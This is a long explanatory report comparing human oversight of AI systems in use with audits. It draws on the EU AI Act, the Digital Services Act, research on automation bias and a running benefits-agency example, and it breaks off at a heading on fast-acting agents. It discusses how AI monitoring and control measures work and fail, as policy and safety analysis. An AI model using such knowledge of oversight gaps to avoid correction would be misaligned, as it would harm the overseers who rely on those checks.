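# Human Oversight and Auditing of AI Systems: How They Differ and Which Laws Require Each

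## What it means to oversee an AI system and to audit one

Human oversight and auditing are two ways of keeping an artificial intelligence (AI) system under control. In human oversight, people supervise an AI system while it is in use and can correct its results, override them or stop the system. An audit is a bounded examination of a system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria that ends in a reported verdict. Lawmakers in the European Union and some US states have made both legal duties, though not always for the same organisations. People often confuse the two, partly because "oversight" in everyday speech can mean any kind of scrutiny, including audits.

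### A caseworker and an auditor

Suppose a public agency receives 10,000 benefit applications a month and screens them with an AI system, which marks each one "grant" or "refuse". The agency bought the system from a company that sells it under the company's own name.

Human oversight happens while an AI system is running, and it changes what happens to a particular applicant. For example, a caseworker reviewing a refusal sees that the system has counted a one-off insurance payout as monthly income, and changes the result to "grant" before a refusal letter goes out. If the same mistake keeps turning up, the caseworker can halt the screening and pass the files to colleagues to decide by hand.

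In the spring, an auditor checks the same agency's results from last year against criteria settled beforehand. For example, the system should not refuse women more often than men in similar circumstances, and a caseworker should have looked at every refusal before it went out. The auditor samples files, compares the figures, interviews staff and writes a report on which criteria the agency met. The audit does not change any applicant's result, so someone the system wrongly turned down last June stays turned down until an official with the power to reopen the file does so.

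A caseworker who reviews refusals one at a time can find each of them defensible and never notice that the system refuses people from one district far more often than people from the next. That pattern appears only when somebody counts a year of results. But the auditor may never open the file with the insurance payout. The same is true at an employer that screens 10,000 job applications a month, where a recruiter has the caseworker's role.

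### The terms

Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, the software company in the example is the provider and the agency is the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. An agency that commissioned its own system and ran it under its own name would be both.

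Both the provider and the deployer have a part in oversight. Article 14 of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". The overseers must be able to disregard or reverse a result, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. The deployer supplies these people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that oversight is a deliberate activity, which means an organisation has to assign particular people to the job, train them and fit them into its structure. The agency therefore cannot count a clerk who happens to notice an odd refusal as its oversight.

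Gaube and colleagues also use "oversight" more widely, to include developers who track how a system's performance drifts over months and compliance officers who enforce rules on it. Article 14 uses the narrower sense, supervision of a system in use. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy regulator, also concentrates on this sense in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), because while a system is running, a person can still look at a result and step in before it takes effect.

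A human in the loop approves each decision before it takes effect, while a human on the loop monitors the system and steps in when needed. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the first to a gate and the second to a switch. If a caseworker must sign each refusal before the agency sends it, the caseworker is a gate, and no refusals go out on a day when all the caseworkers are ill. If refusals go out automatically at midnight unless a caseworker pulls them back, the caseworker is a switch, and every refusal would go out that day.

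Lawyers make much the same distinction. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) defines a human in the loop as an individual involved in "a single, particular algorithmic decision". A human on the loop oversees the process, and if nobody holds either position, the human is "off the loop". The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI added the human in command, who decides whether, when and how to use the system. According to *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary from In Principle, this person need not look at individual decisions. For a system that sets pay rises, the person in command might check only that the overall results keep to a set level of parity.

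A person can hold any of these positions without paying attention. Baum and Laux count a mandatory signature as a gate even when it has become routine, so a caseworker who signs refusals without reading them is still in the loop. For oversight in the legal sense, they also require that the person have the ability, information and authority to intervene effectively.

"Audit" has a settled meaning in management standards. ERA's *Audit*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency, reproduces the definition from ISO, the international standards body: a systematic and independent process of gathering evidence and judging it objectively to determine how far an organisation fulfils the audit criteria. Those criteria can be a statute, a technical standard or the organisation's own policies, according to ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026). The guidelines also classify audits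 by who conducts them. The benefits agency conducts a first-party audit when it examines itself and a second-party audit when it examines its software supplier. Outside bodies conduct third-party audits, and ISO includes audits under statutes and regulations in this group.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for examining the companies that build the most advanced AI, distinguishes evaluation, which measures or analyses a system or an organisation, from verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true. Working out how often the screening system makes mistakes is evaluation, while checking the agency's statement that a caseworker reads every refusal is verification. An auditor may do both, and then has to say whether the results meet the criteria.

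### Where the two practices come from

Human oversight comes partly from industry. By the early 1980s automatic controls ran much of the work in chemical plants and on flight decks, and engineers had to decide what was left for people to do. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote that they usually had the operator watch whether the automatic system was working correctly and, if it was not, take over or call someone more experienced. Bainbridge thought this a strange job to give anyone, since the plant had installed the system because it did the work better than the operator. A text from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) lists more duties for the supervisor of an automated system: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing faults, intervening and learning from experience.

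The other root is a worry about official decisions that nobody takes responsibility for. *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) traces this worry to France in the 1970s. A news report revealed that the government wanted to link all its data on each citizen through a single identifier, in a database called SAFARI, and the scandal led to a data protection law in 1978. The government's draft banned fully automated decisions in courts and public administration. Parliament extended the ban to private organisations, and in the courts the ban covered even software that only supported a decision. The legislators admitted that human decisions were fallible too, but they feared a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer". A 1995 EU directive applied a softened version of the rule to every member state, and it survives as Article 22 of the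 General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

The caseworker watches for faults, as the plant operator does, and is accountable for the decision, as the official is.

Auditing began with financial accounts. The word comes from the Latin *auditus*, "a hearing", because Roman officials listened to people give their accounts aloud (Mökander, *Auditing of AI*, 2023). Medieval auditors checked the honesty of people who handled funds. The modern profession dates from 1844, when the British Parliament made company directors issue audited accounts to investors, who could not watch the managers of large companies themselves. According to *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), auditors kept to their manual procedures when automated accounting systems appeared in the 1950s, and audited "around the computer" until growing automation forced them to examine the systems directly.

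Two other traditions have shaped AI audits. Safety auditors, whose trade goes back to the factories of nineteenth-century Britain, check whether a business follows its own rules and the law. Social scientists use "audit study" for a type of field experiment. In one that Mökander describes, researchers answered job advertisements with similar invented résumés under white-sounding and black-sounding names, and the white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks. Researchers can run this kind of audit without the cooperation of the organisation they are studying, and often do so to expose it. ProPublica, a US news organisation, took a similar approach when it examined COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) cites ProPublica's finding of bias against defendants of colour as an example of what an audit can uncover.

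Lawmakers have mostly modeled AI audits on financial audits. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an October 2026 article by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, likens AI auditors to the firms that audit corporate accounts. It reports that a new Illinois law requires yearly independent audits of the companies that develop the most advanced models. The comparison is limited because financial auditing is an old profession with certified members and agreed methods, while Mökander found in 2023 that AI auditing had no equally rigorous institutions to support it.

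### Testing before release, and inspection by a regulator

The software company will have tested its screening system before selling it. The AI Act defines testing data as data for an independent evaluation that confirms a system's expected performance before it reaches the market. Such a test produces a measurement that an auditor might later use as evidence, but it is not an audit on its own. It is also not oversight, because no real applicant is waiting for the result and there is no decision yet to override.

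*Frontier AI Auditing* reports that government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems in advanced models before release, which the developers then addressed. The paper also warns that a one-time assessment can soon go out of date, because companies keep changing their systems and customers find new uses for them. Even if the benefits agency's software stayed the same, a test would reveal little about later refusals if parliament had since changed the rules on who qualifies.

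Regulators can give orders, but auditors cannot. Under the AI Act, each country has a market surveillance authority, and In Principle notes that this authority can order a system off the market if it finds that the system is dangerous and breaks the Act. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, shows how the two roles connect. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU must pay for an independent audit at least once a year, as EUR-Lex's *Digital Services Act* summary explains. The company chooses the auditor, subject to rules on independence and expertise, and later publishes the report. The European Commission can take the report into account when it supervises the company, but the Commission decides whether to act on it.

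### Why "after the fact" does not mean after harm

Audits are often described as looking at things after the fact, meaning that an auditor examines what somebody has already built or done, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Mökander defines the object of an AI audit as an entity's "past or present behaviour", and points out that since the 1980s financial auditors have examined how organisations manage risks as well as whether past transactions were in order.

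An auditor could therefore visit the benefits agency before the system screens its first applicant and review the design documents, the staffing plan and the training course for caseworkers. If the plan gave one caseworker more refusals than anyone could read in a day, the auditor could report the problem before it harmed an applicant. The Digital Services Act likewise requires yearly audits whether or not anything has gone wrong. But an auditor cannot examine a decision that the system has yet to make, so only someone at work when the system produces a faulty refusal can catch it.

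### Why the difference matters in law

Oversight and auditing do different things, so an organisation can meet a legal duty to do one while breaching a duty to do the other. A platform that pays people to watch its algorithms round the clock must still undergo its yearly audit under the Digital Services Act. From December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, Article 14 of the AI Act will require that someone have the power to reverse a high-risk system's results, and a favourable audit report does not give anyone that power.

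Suppose the benefits agency has both an oversight duty and an audit duty. If its caseworkers carefully reversed bad refusals every day but it never commissioned the required audit, it would break the law even though its applicants were well served. The agency could also pass its audit in the spring, then move the caseworkers to other work in the summer to save money and let refusals go out without human review. The audit report would still be accurate for the year it covered, but the agency would be in breach of its oversight duty from the first day that nobody could step in.

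## How the two differ in timing, object, power and legal duty

A caseworker who overrides refusals and an auditor who reviews a year of them differ on nearly every point a lawmaker must specify. They typically compare as follows.

| Point of comparison | Human oversight | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | While the system is in use | At set intervals, or once before launch |
| Object | Single results, or the flow of results as it happens | Results over a period, and the organisation's rules, staffing and design choices |
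| Who does the work | Trained staff of the organisation that uses the system | Internal auditors, a customer or an outside firm |
| Independence | Low, since overseers usually work for the organisation | Low for internal auditors, higher for outside firms |
| Power | Disregard or reverse a result, stop the system | Gather evidence, judge it and report |
| What remains afterwards | A corrected result and an entry in a log | A report with a verdict |
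| Who owes the legal duty | The deployer, with a design duty for the provider | The organisation that undergoes the audit |
| Proof of compliance | Evidence that someone could step in whenever the system ran | The report itself |
| Who may see the proof | The organisation, and a regulator that asks for it | The organisation, its regulator and sometimes the public |
| What an affected person gains | A chance that someone corrects the result in time | Better treatment of later applicants, if the organisation acts on the report |

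### When each takes place and who can act

Baum and Laux distinguish oversight from later review by whether someone can intervene before a result takes effect, not by how much time has passed. If the agency's system writes refusals all week and the agency posts them on Friday afternoon, a caseworker who reads them on Friday morning can still stop any of them. Baum and Laux class this as real-time supervision with a delay. If the agency posts each refusal as soon as the system writes it, the same Friday reading comes too late for those applicants and can only improve next week's results.

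People can also do part of the oversight before a system acts. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, describe the head of a research group whose email is handled by an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. The agent deals with dozens of messages an hour, and approving each reply would defeat the purpose of having it. The group head instead writes rules beforehand about what the agent may send and which messages it must pass on, then reads its logs and revises the rules. Baum and colleagues count this as human oversight because it is part of running the agent, whereas they treat audits and design reviews as other forms of oversight that belong to the system's wider lifecycle. They suggest that rules set in advance could fit Article 14 of the AI Act, though the rules would have to include points at which the agent calls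 in a person.

An auditor can examine the overseers. The EDPS recommends regular outside audits of how far operators depend on a system's output and whether they have the time and information to step in. An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. This figure is not enough to determine whether the officers thought about each case before agreeing, because officers who did would also usually agree with a very accurate algorithm.

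Overseers usually work for the organisation whose system they supervise, and their managers can discourage them from using their powers. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used a profiling algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the authority to change a category, but according to the EDPS some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from higher up. An internal auditor has the same employer as the advisers. An outside auditor does not answer to those managers, but can still have a financial tie to the organisation. Under the Digital Services Act, for example, a platform chooses and pays its own auditor.

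Only the overseer can change a result. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), the paper on which the EDPS bases its definition, makes that power a condition of effective oversight. An auditor can recommend that the agency reopen a file, but the agency can decline. If auditors could correct refusals themselves, they would be judging their own decisions the next year.

### How the legal duties compare

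An oversight duty falls mainly on the organisation that runs the system. Under the AI Act, that organisation must assign oversight to competent staff with enough authority, as *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) sets out. An audit duty falls on the organisation being audited, even when an outsider carries out the whole audit.

It is easy to check whether an organisation has had an audit by looking for that year's report, though judging the audit's quality is harder. Oversight is more difficult to check because it must be available whenever the system is running. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* points out that Article 14 requires a person who can override the system, so showing that someone was at the desk is not enough. Article 14, as quoted in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), also requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the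 risks, level of autonomy and context of use", which gives an inspector no fixed number of caseworkers or minutes per file to measure. Gaube and colleagues likewise warn that such requirements are difficult to turn into testable criteria.

Records of past overrides are of limited use. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a 2026 discussion on the European Commission's Futurium website, gives the hypothetical example of a doctor who overrides a confident AI recommendation. Six months later, the hospital can probably show that the override happened, but it may be unable to show what was on the doctor's screen, which version of the model was running or whether the doctor could still have changed the outcome. The contributor who wrote the example promotes a record-keeping framework for this purpose and gives no figures on how many organisations have the problem. The concern is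 still reasonable, because a hospital cannot reconstruct what the screen showed if nobody saved it.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* concludes that until the AI Act's oversight duties take effect, only contracts between suppliers and customers can settle whether a promised human fallback is real, and that even contracts may not settle it.

Override logs often contain personal details, so they normally stay inside the organisation unless a regulator asks for them. Audit reports can reach more people, and anyone can read those that platforms publish under the Digital Services Act. However, these published reports rarely show whether anyone looked at a particular decision.

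A caseworker may prevent a wrong refusal without the applicant ever hearing about it, while an audit mostly helps people who apply later. A duty to employ caseworkers does not by itself let the applicant demand anything from them. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation at All?* (2025) explains that the AI Act does let people complain to a market surveillance authority and obtain an explanation of a decision that significantly affects their rights.

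### Control, monitoring and oversight

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use "oversight" in almost the opposite sense from this report. They call the whole field supervision and divide it into control and oversight. Control covers human or automated measures taken before or during use to prevent a failure, such as a programmed limit, a shutdown procedure or a person who approves each decision. Oversight is either review after the event or the work of managers and governing bodies. In their terms, the caseworker who signs each refusal exercises control and the auditor exercises oversight.

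Manheim and Homewood call oversight active when a person is watching or examining the system. It is passive when nobody is continuously involved and people respond to an alert or study what happened afterwards. They also sort it by purpose:

- Preventive oversight looks for faults before they do damage. In red-teaming, for example, testers attack a system before release to find its weaknesses.
- Remedial oversight corrects errors. A bank that discovers a fraudulent payment soon enough can reverse it.
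- Non-reactive oversight does not stop or repair the failure in question. Accident and near-miss reports help an organisation, or other firms, to avoid a repeat.
- Anticipatory oversight works through incentives, because managers who expect someone to examine their failures have a reason to take more care beforehand. (Baum and colleagues use "anticipatory" for something else, the rules that a person sets before an agent acts.)

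Control and oversight sometimes overlap. Manheim and Homewood describe active oversight as including a person who monitors a system in real time and intervenes, which is hard to distinguish from control. They also acknowledge that preventive oversight always needs some form of control to act on its findings.

Their factory example has a similar difficulty. A human inspector passes or rejects the products of an automated line. If managers describe the line and the inspector as separate systems, the inspector is providing active oversight and remedying the line's errors. If they describe both as a single system, the inspector is a human in the loop and so part of the control, even though the job is the same. Manheim and Homewood leave the choice to managers, as long as they state clearly how the supervision works and what it is for. The choice could matter more in law, because managers could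 meet or fail a duty of "oversight", in this sense, just by changing how they describe the system.

Baum and Laux handle the same boundary problem by considering one decision at a time. In a self-driving car, the driver might be a gate for lane changes, which need the driver's approval, and a switch for routes, which the car chooses unless the driver objects. The car might also brake in an emergency faster than any driver could respond, so the driver can influence emergency braking only by adjusting its settings beforehand.

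Manheim and Homewood treat all audits as oversight rather than control. They class audits before deployment, like red-teaming, as active and preventive, and they list internal audits and outside compliance reviews among the methods that work after the event. They also think outside review may be necessary, because companies have reasons to hide their failures or not to look hard for them.

Manheim and Homewood draw partly on research into company boards. For *Differentiating Control, Monitoring and Oversight* (2017), Cullen and Brennan held 25 interviews and a six-hour focus group with investment fund directors. These funds typically have no employees. The firm that launches a fund, or promoter, picks the directors and makes the main decisions, and specialist companies do much of the daily work. None of the directors used the word "control" for their own role.

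Cullen and Brennan classify such roles by whether people observe the work directly and whether they can act directly. People who do both have control, and those who observe directly but can't act directly are monitoring. Oversight is weaker because people observe from a distance and can act only through others. Those who observe from a distance but can act directly are engaged in shareholder activism, such as investors withdrawing their money from a fund. By this test, the caseworker has control, and an outside auditor resembles a fund director. The comparison is imperfect because an auditor who samples files sees more of the agency's work than a fund director sees of the fund's. The interviews also concern boards with unusually little power, so they are weak evidence of what "oversight" should mean in a law on AI.

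The EDPS defines human oversight as the work of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. It accepts that oversight can also take place before deployment, and adds that human judgment can help in audits after a decision. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of such work, similarly defines oversight as supervision by someone who typically has the authority to influence the system.

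Gaube and colleagues also require that an overseer be able to intervene, but they divide the work into real-time, systemic and compliance layers. In their hiring example, software scores recorded job interviews. It may transcribe answers wrongly and give too low a score if the sound is poor, especially if the applicant's first language is not English. In the real-time layer, a hiring manager sees a warning about the audio and assesses the applicant without the score. In the systemic layer, a technician watches for shifts in particular groups' scores and can switch off the scoring. In the compliance layer, an officer decides whether a reported problem amounts to unfairness and can also stop the scoring. An outside auditor who can only report has no obvious place in any layer. Gaube and colleagues also identified a risk while working through the example, which is that when there are several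 official overseers, each may leave a problem to the others.

### Three hard cases

Some common safeguards have features of both the caseworker's work and the auditor's. For example, the benefits agency might let refused applicants appeal to an official, have software raise an alarm if refusals in any district double within a day, and have a supervisor read a sample of the week's log every Friday. The schemes classify these safeguards differently.

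| Scheme | Appeal to a human | Automatic alarm | Weekly review of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manheim and Homewood | Remedial oversight | Preventive oversight or review after the event | Oversight after the event |
| Cullen and Brennan | Control | No sensible place | Monitoring, or oversight if the reviewer is distant from the work |
| EDPS | A source of feedback for overseers | A tool for an overseer | A fallback when people cannot check every decision |
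| Gaube and colleagues | Between layers | A tool for an overseer | Systemic layer |
| Baum and Laux | Real-time supervision, but only if the refusal waits for the appeal | Real-time supervision, if someone can respond before results take effect | Delayed supervision aimed at future results |

The official who hears an appeal can reverse a single refusal, as a caseworker can, but usually does so after the refusal has taken effect. Manheim and Homewood classify appeals to human review as remedial. The layers that Gaube and colleagues propose do not cover appeals. Their real-time overseers correct single results before harm occurs, and their systemic overseers study many results to prevent future harm, but the appeal official corrects one result after the harm. The applicant must also start the appeal, so it does not help people who do not realise that their refusal was wrong.

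An alarm can detect a jump in refusals, but someone has to decide whether the jump is a fault and what to do about it. Manheim and Homewood classify anomaly detection inconsistently. They first describe it as passive and preventive, because the alert lets a person intervene, but later list it with management reviews after the event. Either classification could be right, depending on whether the refusals have already gone out. Cullen and Brennan's scheme does not work for this case, because an official who learns of the problem from a distance and can stop the system directly would count as a shareholder activist.

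The EDPS treats an alert as a way to bring in a person. For instance, it recommends that a welfare system alert an operator when someone's income records conflict with the income they declared. Baum and colleagues would also look at whoever set up the alert, because their anticipatory oversight includes deciding in advance what will summon a person. If nobody responds to alerts at weekends, the agency has no one who can intervene then, however good the software is.

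The Friday review looks most like an audit, and Baum and Laux give "weekly audits" as an example of delayed supervision. But the supervisor can order a change on the spot and does not have to apply stated criteria or report a verdict. If the agency wrote down criteria and had someone independent of the caseworkers report whether they were met, the review would become an internal audit. The EDPS warns that harm may occur before anyone reads a sample, and that errors affecting people outside the sample may go unnoticed. Manheim and Homewood add that searching logs for past errors works only if the procedure can establish what happened.

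### What a law loses by using one word for all of them

If a statute required only "human oversight" of the agency's benefit decisions, the agency could point to its caseworkers, its appeals, its alarm or its Friday review, and find a published definition to support each one. These safeguards differ greatly in how much they help an applicant who needs the money for next month's rent. A caseworker can stop a wrong refusal before it reaches the applicant. An appeal can correct it weeks later, if the applicant files one. The alarm helps only if the same error affects enough people in one district, and the Friday review helps only if the sample includes the applicant's file and the supervisor reopens it.

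A regulator would not know what evidence to ask for either, because staffing records would matter for the caseworkers, waiting times for the appeals and response times for the alarm. The agency might even offer a yearly audit as its oversight. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers people who find work through apps, already combines some of these activities. Its "human oversight" provisions include an evaluation of automated decisions at least every two years. Manheim and Homewood worry that the AI Act leaves standards bodies to work out what meaningful oversight is, and they repeat the researcher Koulu's warning that a human in the loop may become an "empty procedural shell".

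Stricter definitions would also cause problems. Manheim and Homewood's categories depend on where managers draw a system's boundary. A law that recognised only real-time intervention would exclude the technician in the hiring example, who may be the only person able to see that scores are falling for one group. Lawmakers can avoid much of the argument over definitions by stating what a person must be able to do, and by when. Article 14 does this for supervision while a system is in use. If lawmakers also want appeals, log reviews or audits, they need to require each one explicitly.

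## How people oversee AI systems in use, and how often they catch errors

To stop a wrong refusal, a caseworker must receive the file, notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, have the authority to change the result, and do so before the letter goes out. If each of the five steps worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the caseworker would correct only about 59% of the errors (0.9 to the fifth power). In practice the steps are not independent, because a rushed caseworker is less likely to notice an error and has less time to correct it.

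### Where the chain breaks

Many automated systems cannot reliably judge their own limits. For this reason, the EDPS rejects an assumption that organisations often make about human oversight, that a system will hand a case to a person when it cannot deal with it. In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky, so it could not warn the driver, and the crash was fatal. The benefits agency has a similar problem because its caseworkers see only refusals, so nobody reviews the applications that the system wrongly grants.

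People who do receive an output may accept it when they should question it, a tendency called automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that this bias leads people both to follow incorrect advice and to miss problems that the machine did not flag. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy dropped significantly, whatever their level of experience.

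Caseworkers also get little reward for checking carefully. If one refusal in twenty is wrong, a caseworker who signs them all without reading the files is right 95% of the time, while a colleague who reads every file goes through 19 correct refusals for each wrong one.

Someone may see that a result is odd without understanding why. The Boeing 737 MAX had software that automatically adjusted the aircraft's stabiliser and sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. According to the EDPS, the pilots had too little information and training on the software, and they hesitated or struggled to override it in an emergency. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. A caseworker has more time than a pilot, but cannot tell from the word "refuse" on a screen that the system counted an insurance payout as income. The EDPS therefore recommends that systems give a reason and a confidence score for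 each result.

Some overseers have no authority to change how a system is used. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise British school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm. Other overseers have the authority but don't use it. The EDPS notes that operators may fear the consequences of overriding a system that later turns out to be right. Police officers in Durham, England, had the final say on whether to charge a suspect or offer a rehabilitation programme, but they frequently followed the score from a risk-assessment tool. The EDPS advises organisations to treat a system as automatic if staff rely on it this heavily, and to plan their oversight accordingly.

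Having enough time for each review is the easiest requirement to check on paper. Suppose the benefits system refuses 4,000 of the month's 10,000 applicants. A proper check takes 15 minutes, because the caseworker has to open the payslips, compare them with the income the system counted and look for exceptions in the rules. Checking all 4,000 refusals would take 1,000 hours. If each caseworker can spend 120 hours a month on reviews, the agency needs eight or nine. If it employs two, each refusal gets 3.6 minutes. The two caseworkers could still sign all 4,000, and the log of signatures would look the same as if each refusal had been checked properly.

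### What experiments have found

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would prevent an AI system from discriminating. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) first had 528 members of the public add up numbers against the clock and decide how much of a loan to repay. They then showed 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany 12 pairs of these people each and asked them to choose one person from each pair, as if hiring or lending. The professionals earned more for picking people who had done many sums or repaid generously.

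Of the professionals, 460 chose without AI advice and 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The other 477 had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans less so. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the fair AI and the generic AI at the same low rate. Even when the AI's overall grade for one applicant was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. The generic AI still shifted choices against women and Italians. Professionals who chose alone tended to favour women, those with the fair AI did not, and those with the generic AI discriminated against women.

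Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. This fits how often the professionals rejected the AI's advice, but they did not reject it where it was biased, so the system's bias still affected their decisions. EU Policy Lab (2025), a Commission team, summarised the result as evidence that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

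The stakes in the experiment were a few euros, and choosing a stranger to do sums differs from hiring a colleague. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals described pressures that would also exist at work. They put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI and feedback on whether their decisions were right.

A simple number can influence people in the same way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants made decisions using a risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity.

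In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared a person and an AI working together with each working alone. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It did better than either alone when the person was more accurate than the AI, which is less common now that AI systems have improved.

*AI Consilium* (2026), a review of trials in which doctors used AI, reports mixed results. In one randomised trial, access to OpenAI's GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 performed strongly alone. In a later trial on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it but took longer, and they did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. A 2026 trial compared asking the AI first with asking it for a second opinion. Doctors did better with either approach than with conventional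 resources, but again they were not clearly better than the AI alone.

These trials measured overall scores, so they do not show how many of the AI's errors the doctors caught. A doctor who corrects three errors but introduces four lowers the score. For this reason, Gaube and colleagues distinguish three possible goals of oversight: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and producing better results with the AI than either the human or the AI could alone. If a law requires only error detection, an agency could comply and still make its decisions less accurate.

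None of this evidence gives a single rate for how often people catch errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, but says the size and persistence of the bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Some scholars think that oversight rules can do harm even when agencies follow them. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines laws and policies from around the world and finds that many allow government agencies to use an algorithm as long as a person has some control over the final decision. Green objects that legislators had not properly examined whether people can provide this oversight. If they cannot, the policies have "the perverse effect of alleviating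 scrutiny" while the algorithm's faults remain. For example, a parliament might accept a faulty benefits system that it would otherwise have rejected because a caseworker oversees the decisions.

Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the oversight it proposes works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. The benefits agency might, for example, put 100 invented files with known errors among its caseworkers' refusals and count how many they catch. (Auditors could run the same test later.)

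The experiments since 2021 mostly support Green's doubts about what overseers can do. It is harder to establish that oversight rules make lawmakers accept worse systems, because nobody can observe what a parliament would have done without them. The proposal would also be expensive for small agencies, and the results of a trial on one version of the software might not apply to the next.

Another reply is that oversight has purposes other than accuracy. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, connects human oversight with accountability, empathy and preventing bias. An applicant might reasonably want a person who can listen and answer for the decision, even if that person rarely finds a mistake. But this argument only weakly supports oversight by the caseworker who has 3.6 minutes per file and never meets the applicant.

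### The moral crumple zone

If oversight fails, the overseer may take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a human operator with little control over an automated system is blamed for its failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The term reverses the role of a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

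One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it was closed, because the light showed only the signal the system had sent to the valve. The operators misjudged the state of the reactor, and much of the blame fell on them.

In a moral crumple zone, an organisation avoids responsibility by blaming an official, whereas the French legislators of the 1970s worried that officials would blame the computer. Gaube and colleagues warn of the same danger in oversight that gives people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". At the benefits agency, a caseworker signs every wrong refusal. If managers can discipline the caseworker whenever one is discovered, they have less reason to fix the software or hire the other six or seven people.

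Overseers can still be to blame. A caseworker who had 15 minutes, saw the insurance payout, and signed anyway is responsible for that refusal. The five steps of the chain can help an investigator decide whether a caseworker is at fault, by asking at each step whether the caseworker had a real chance to act.

### What improves detection

Many of these failures come from bad design, which organisations can change. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research on two remedies. People rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before they see the AI's recommendation. Explanations can also help, but only when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task from scratch. Otherwise, they can make people trust the AI more. For the benefits agency, a link to the payslip behind each income figure would probably help more than a fluent written explanation.

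Help of this kind does not always work. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged answers from an AI that they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The studies showed how difficult it is to give people useful help with this task. The EDPS recommends training radiologists in the strengths and limits of their AI tools, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for guidance, but neither is evidence that training helps people catch more errors.

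Selective review instead gives caseworkers fewer files to check. At 15 minutes per file, the agency's two caseworkers could properly check 960 refusals a month. Suppose 200 of the 4,000 refusals are wrong, and software selects 960 files with conflicting records, including 140 of the wrong refusals. If the caseworkers catch half of those 140 errors, they correct 70 refusals. To correct as many by reading all 4,000 files, they would have to catch 35% of the errors at 3.6 minutes per file. Under selective review, however, nobody would open the files of the other 60 applicants who were wrongly refused. The agency could reduce that number by adding some files at random, which would also show which errors the software fails to pick out.

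People should review the files where they have something to add. In a case study of lending, HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, found human judgement indispensable particularly in ambiguous cases. Evidence from programmers who use AI agents also supports this. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the AI company's coding agent reject 39% of its plans for whole tasks but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single step. Users often reject a plan as a matter of taste, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch errors, but it does show that people engage with a decision when it is large enough to be worth their attention.

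### Agents that act faster than people can read

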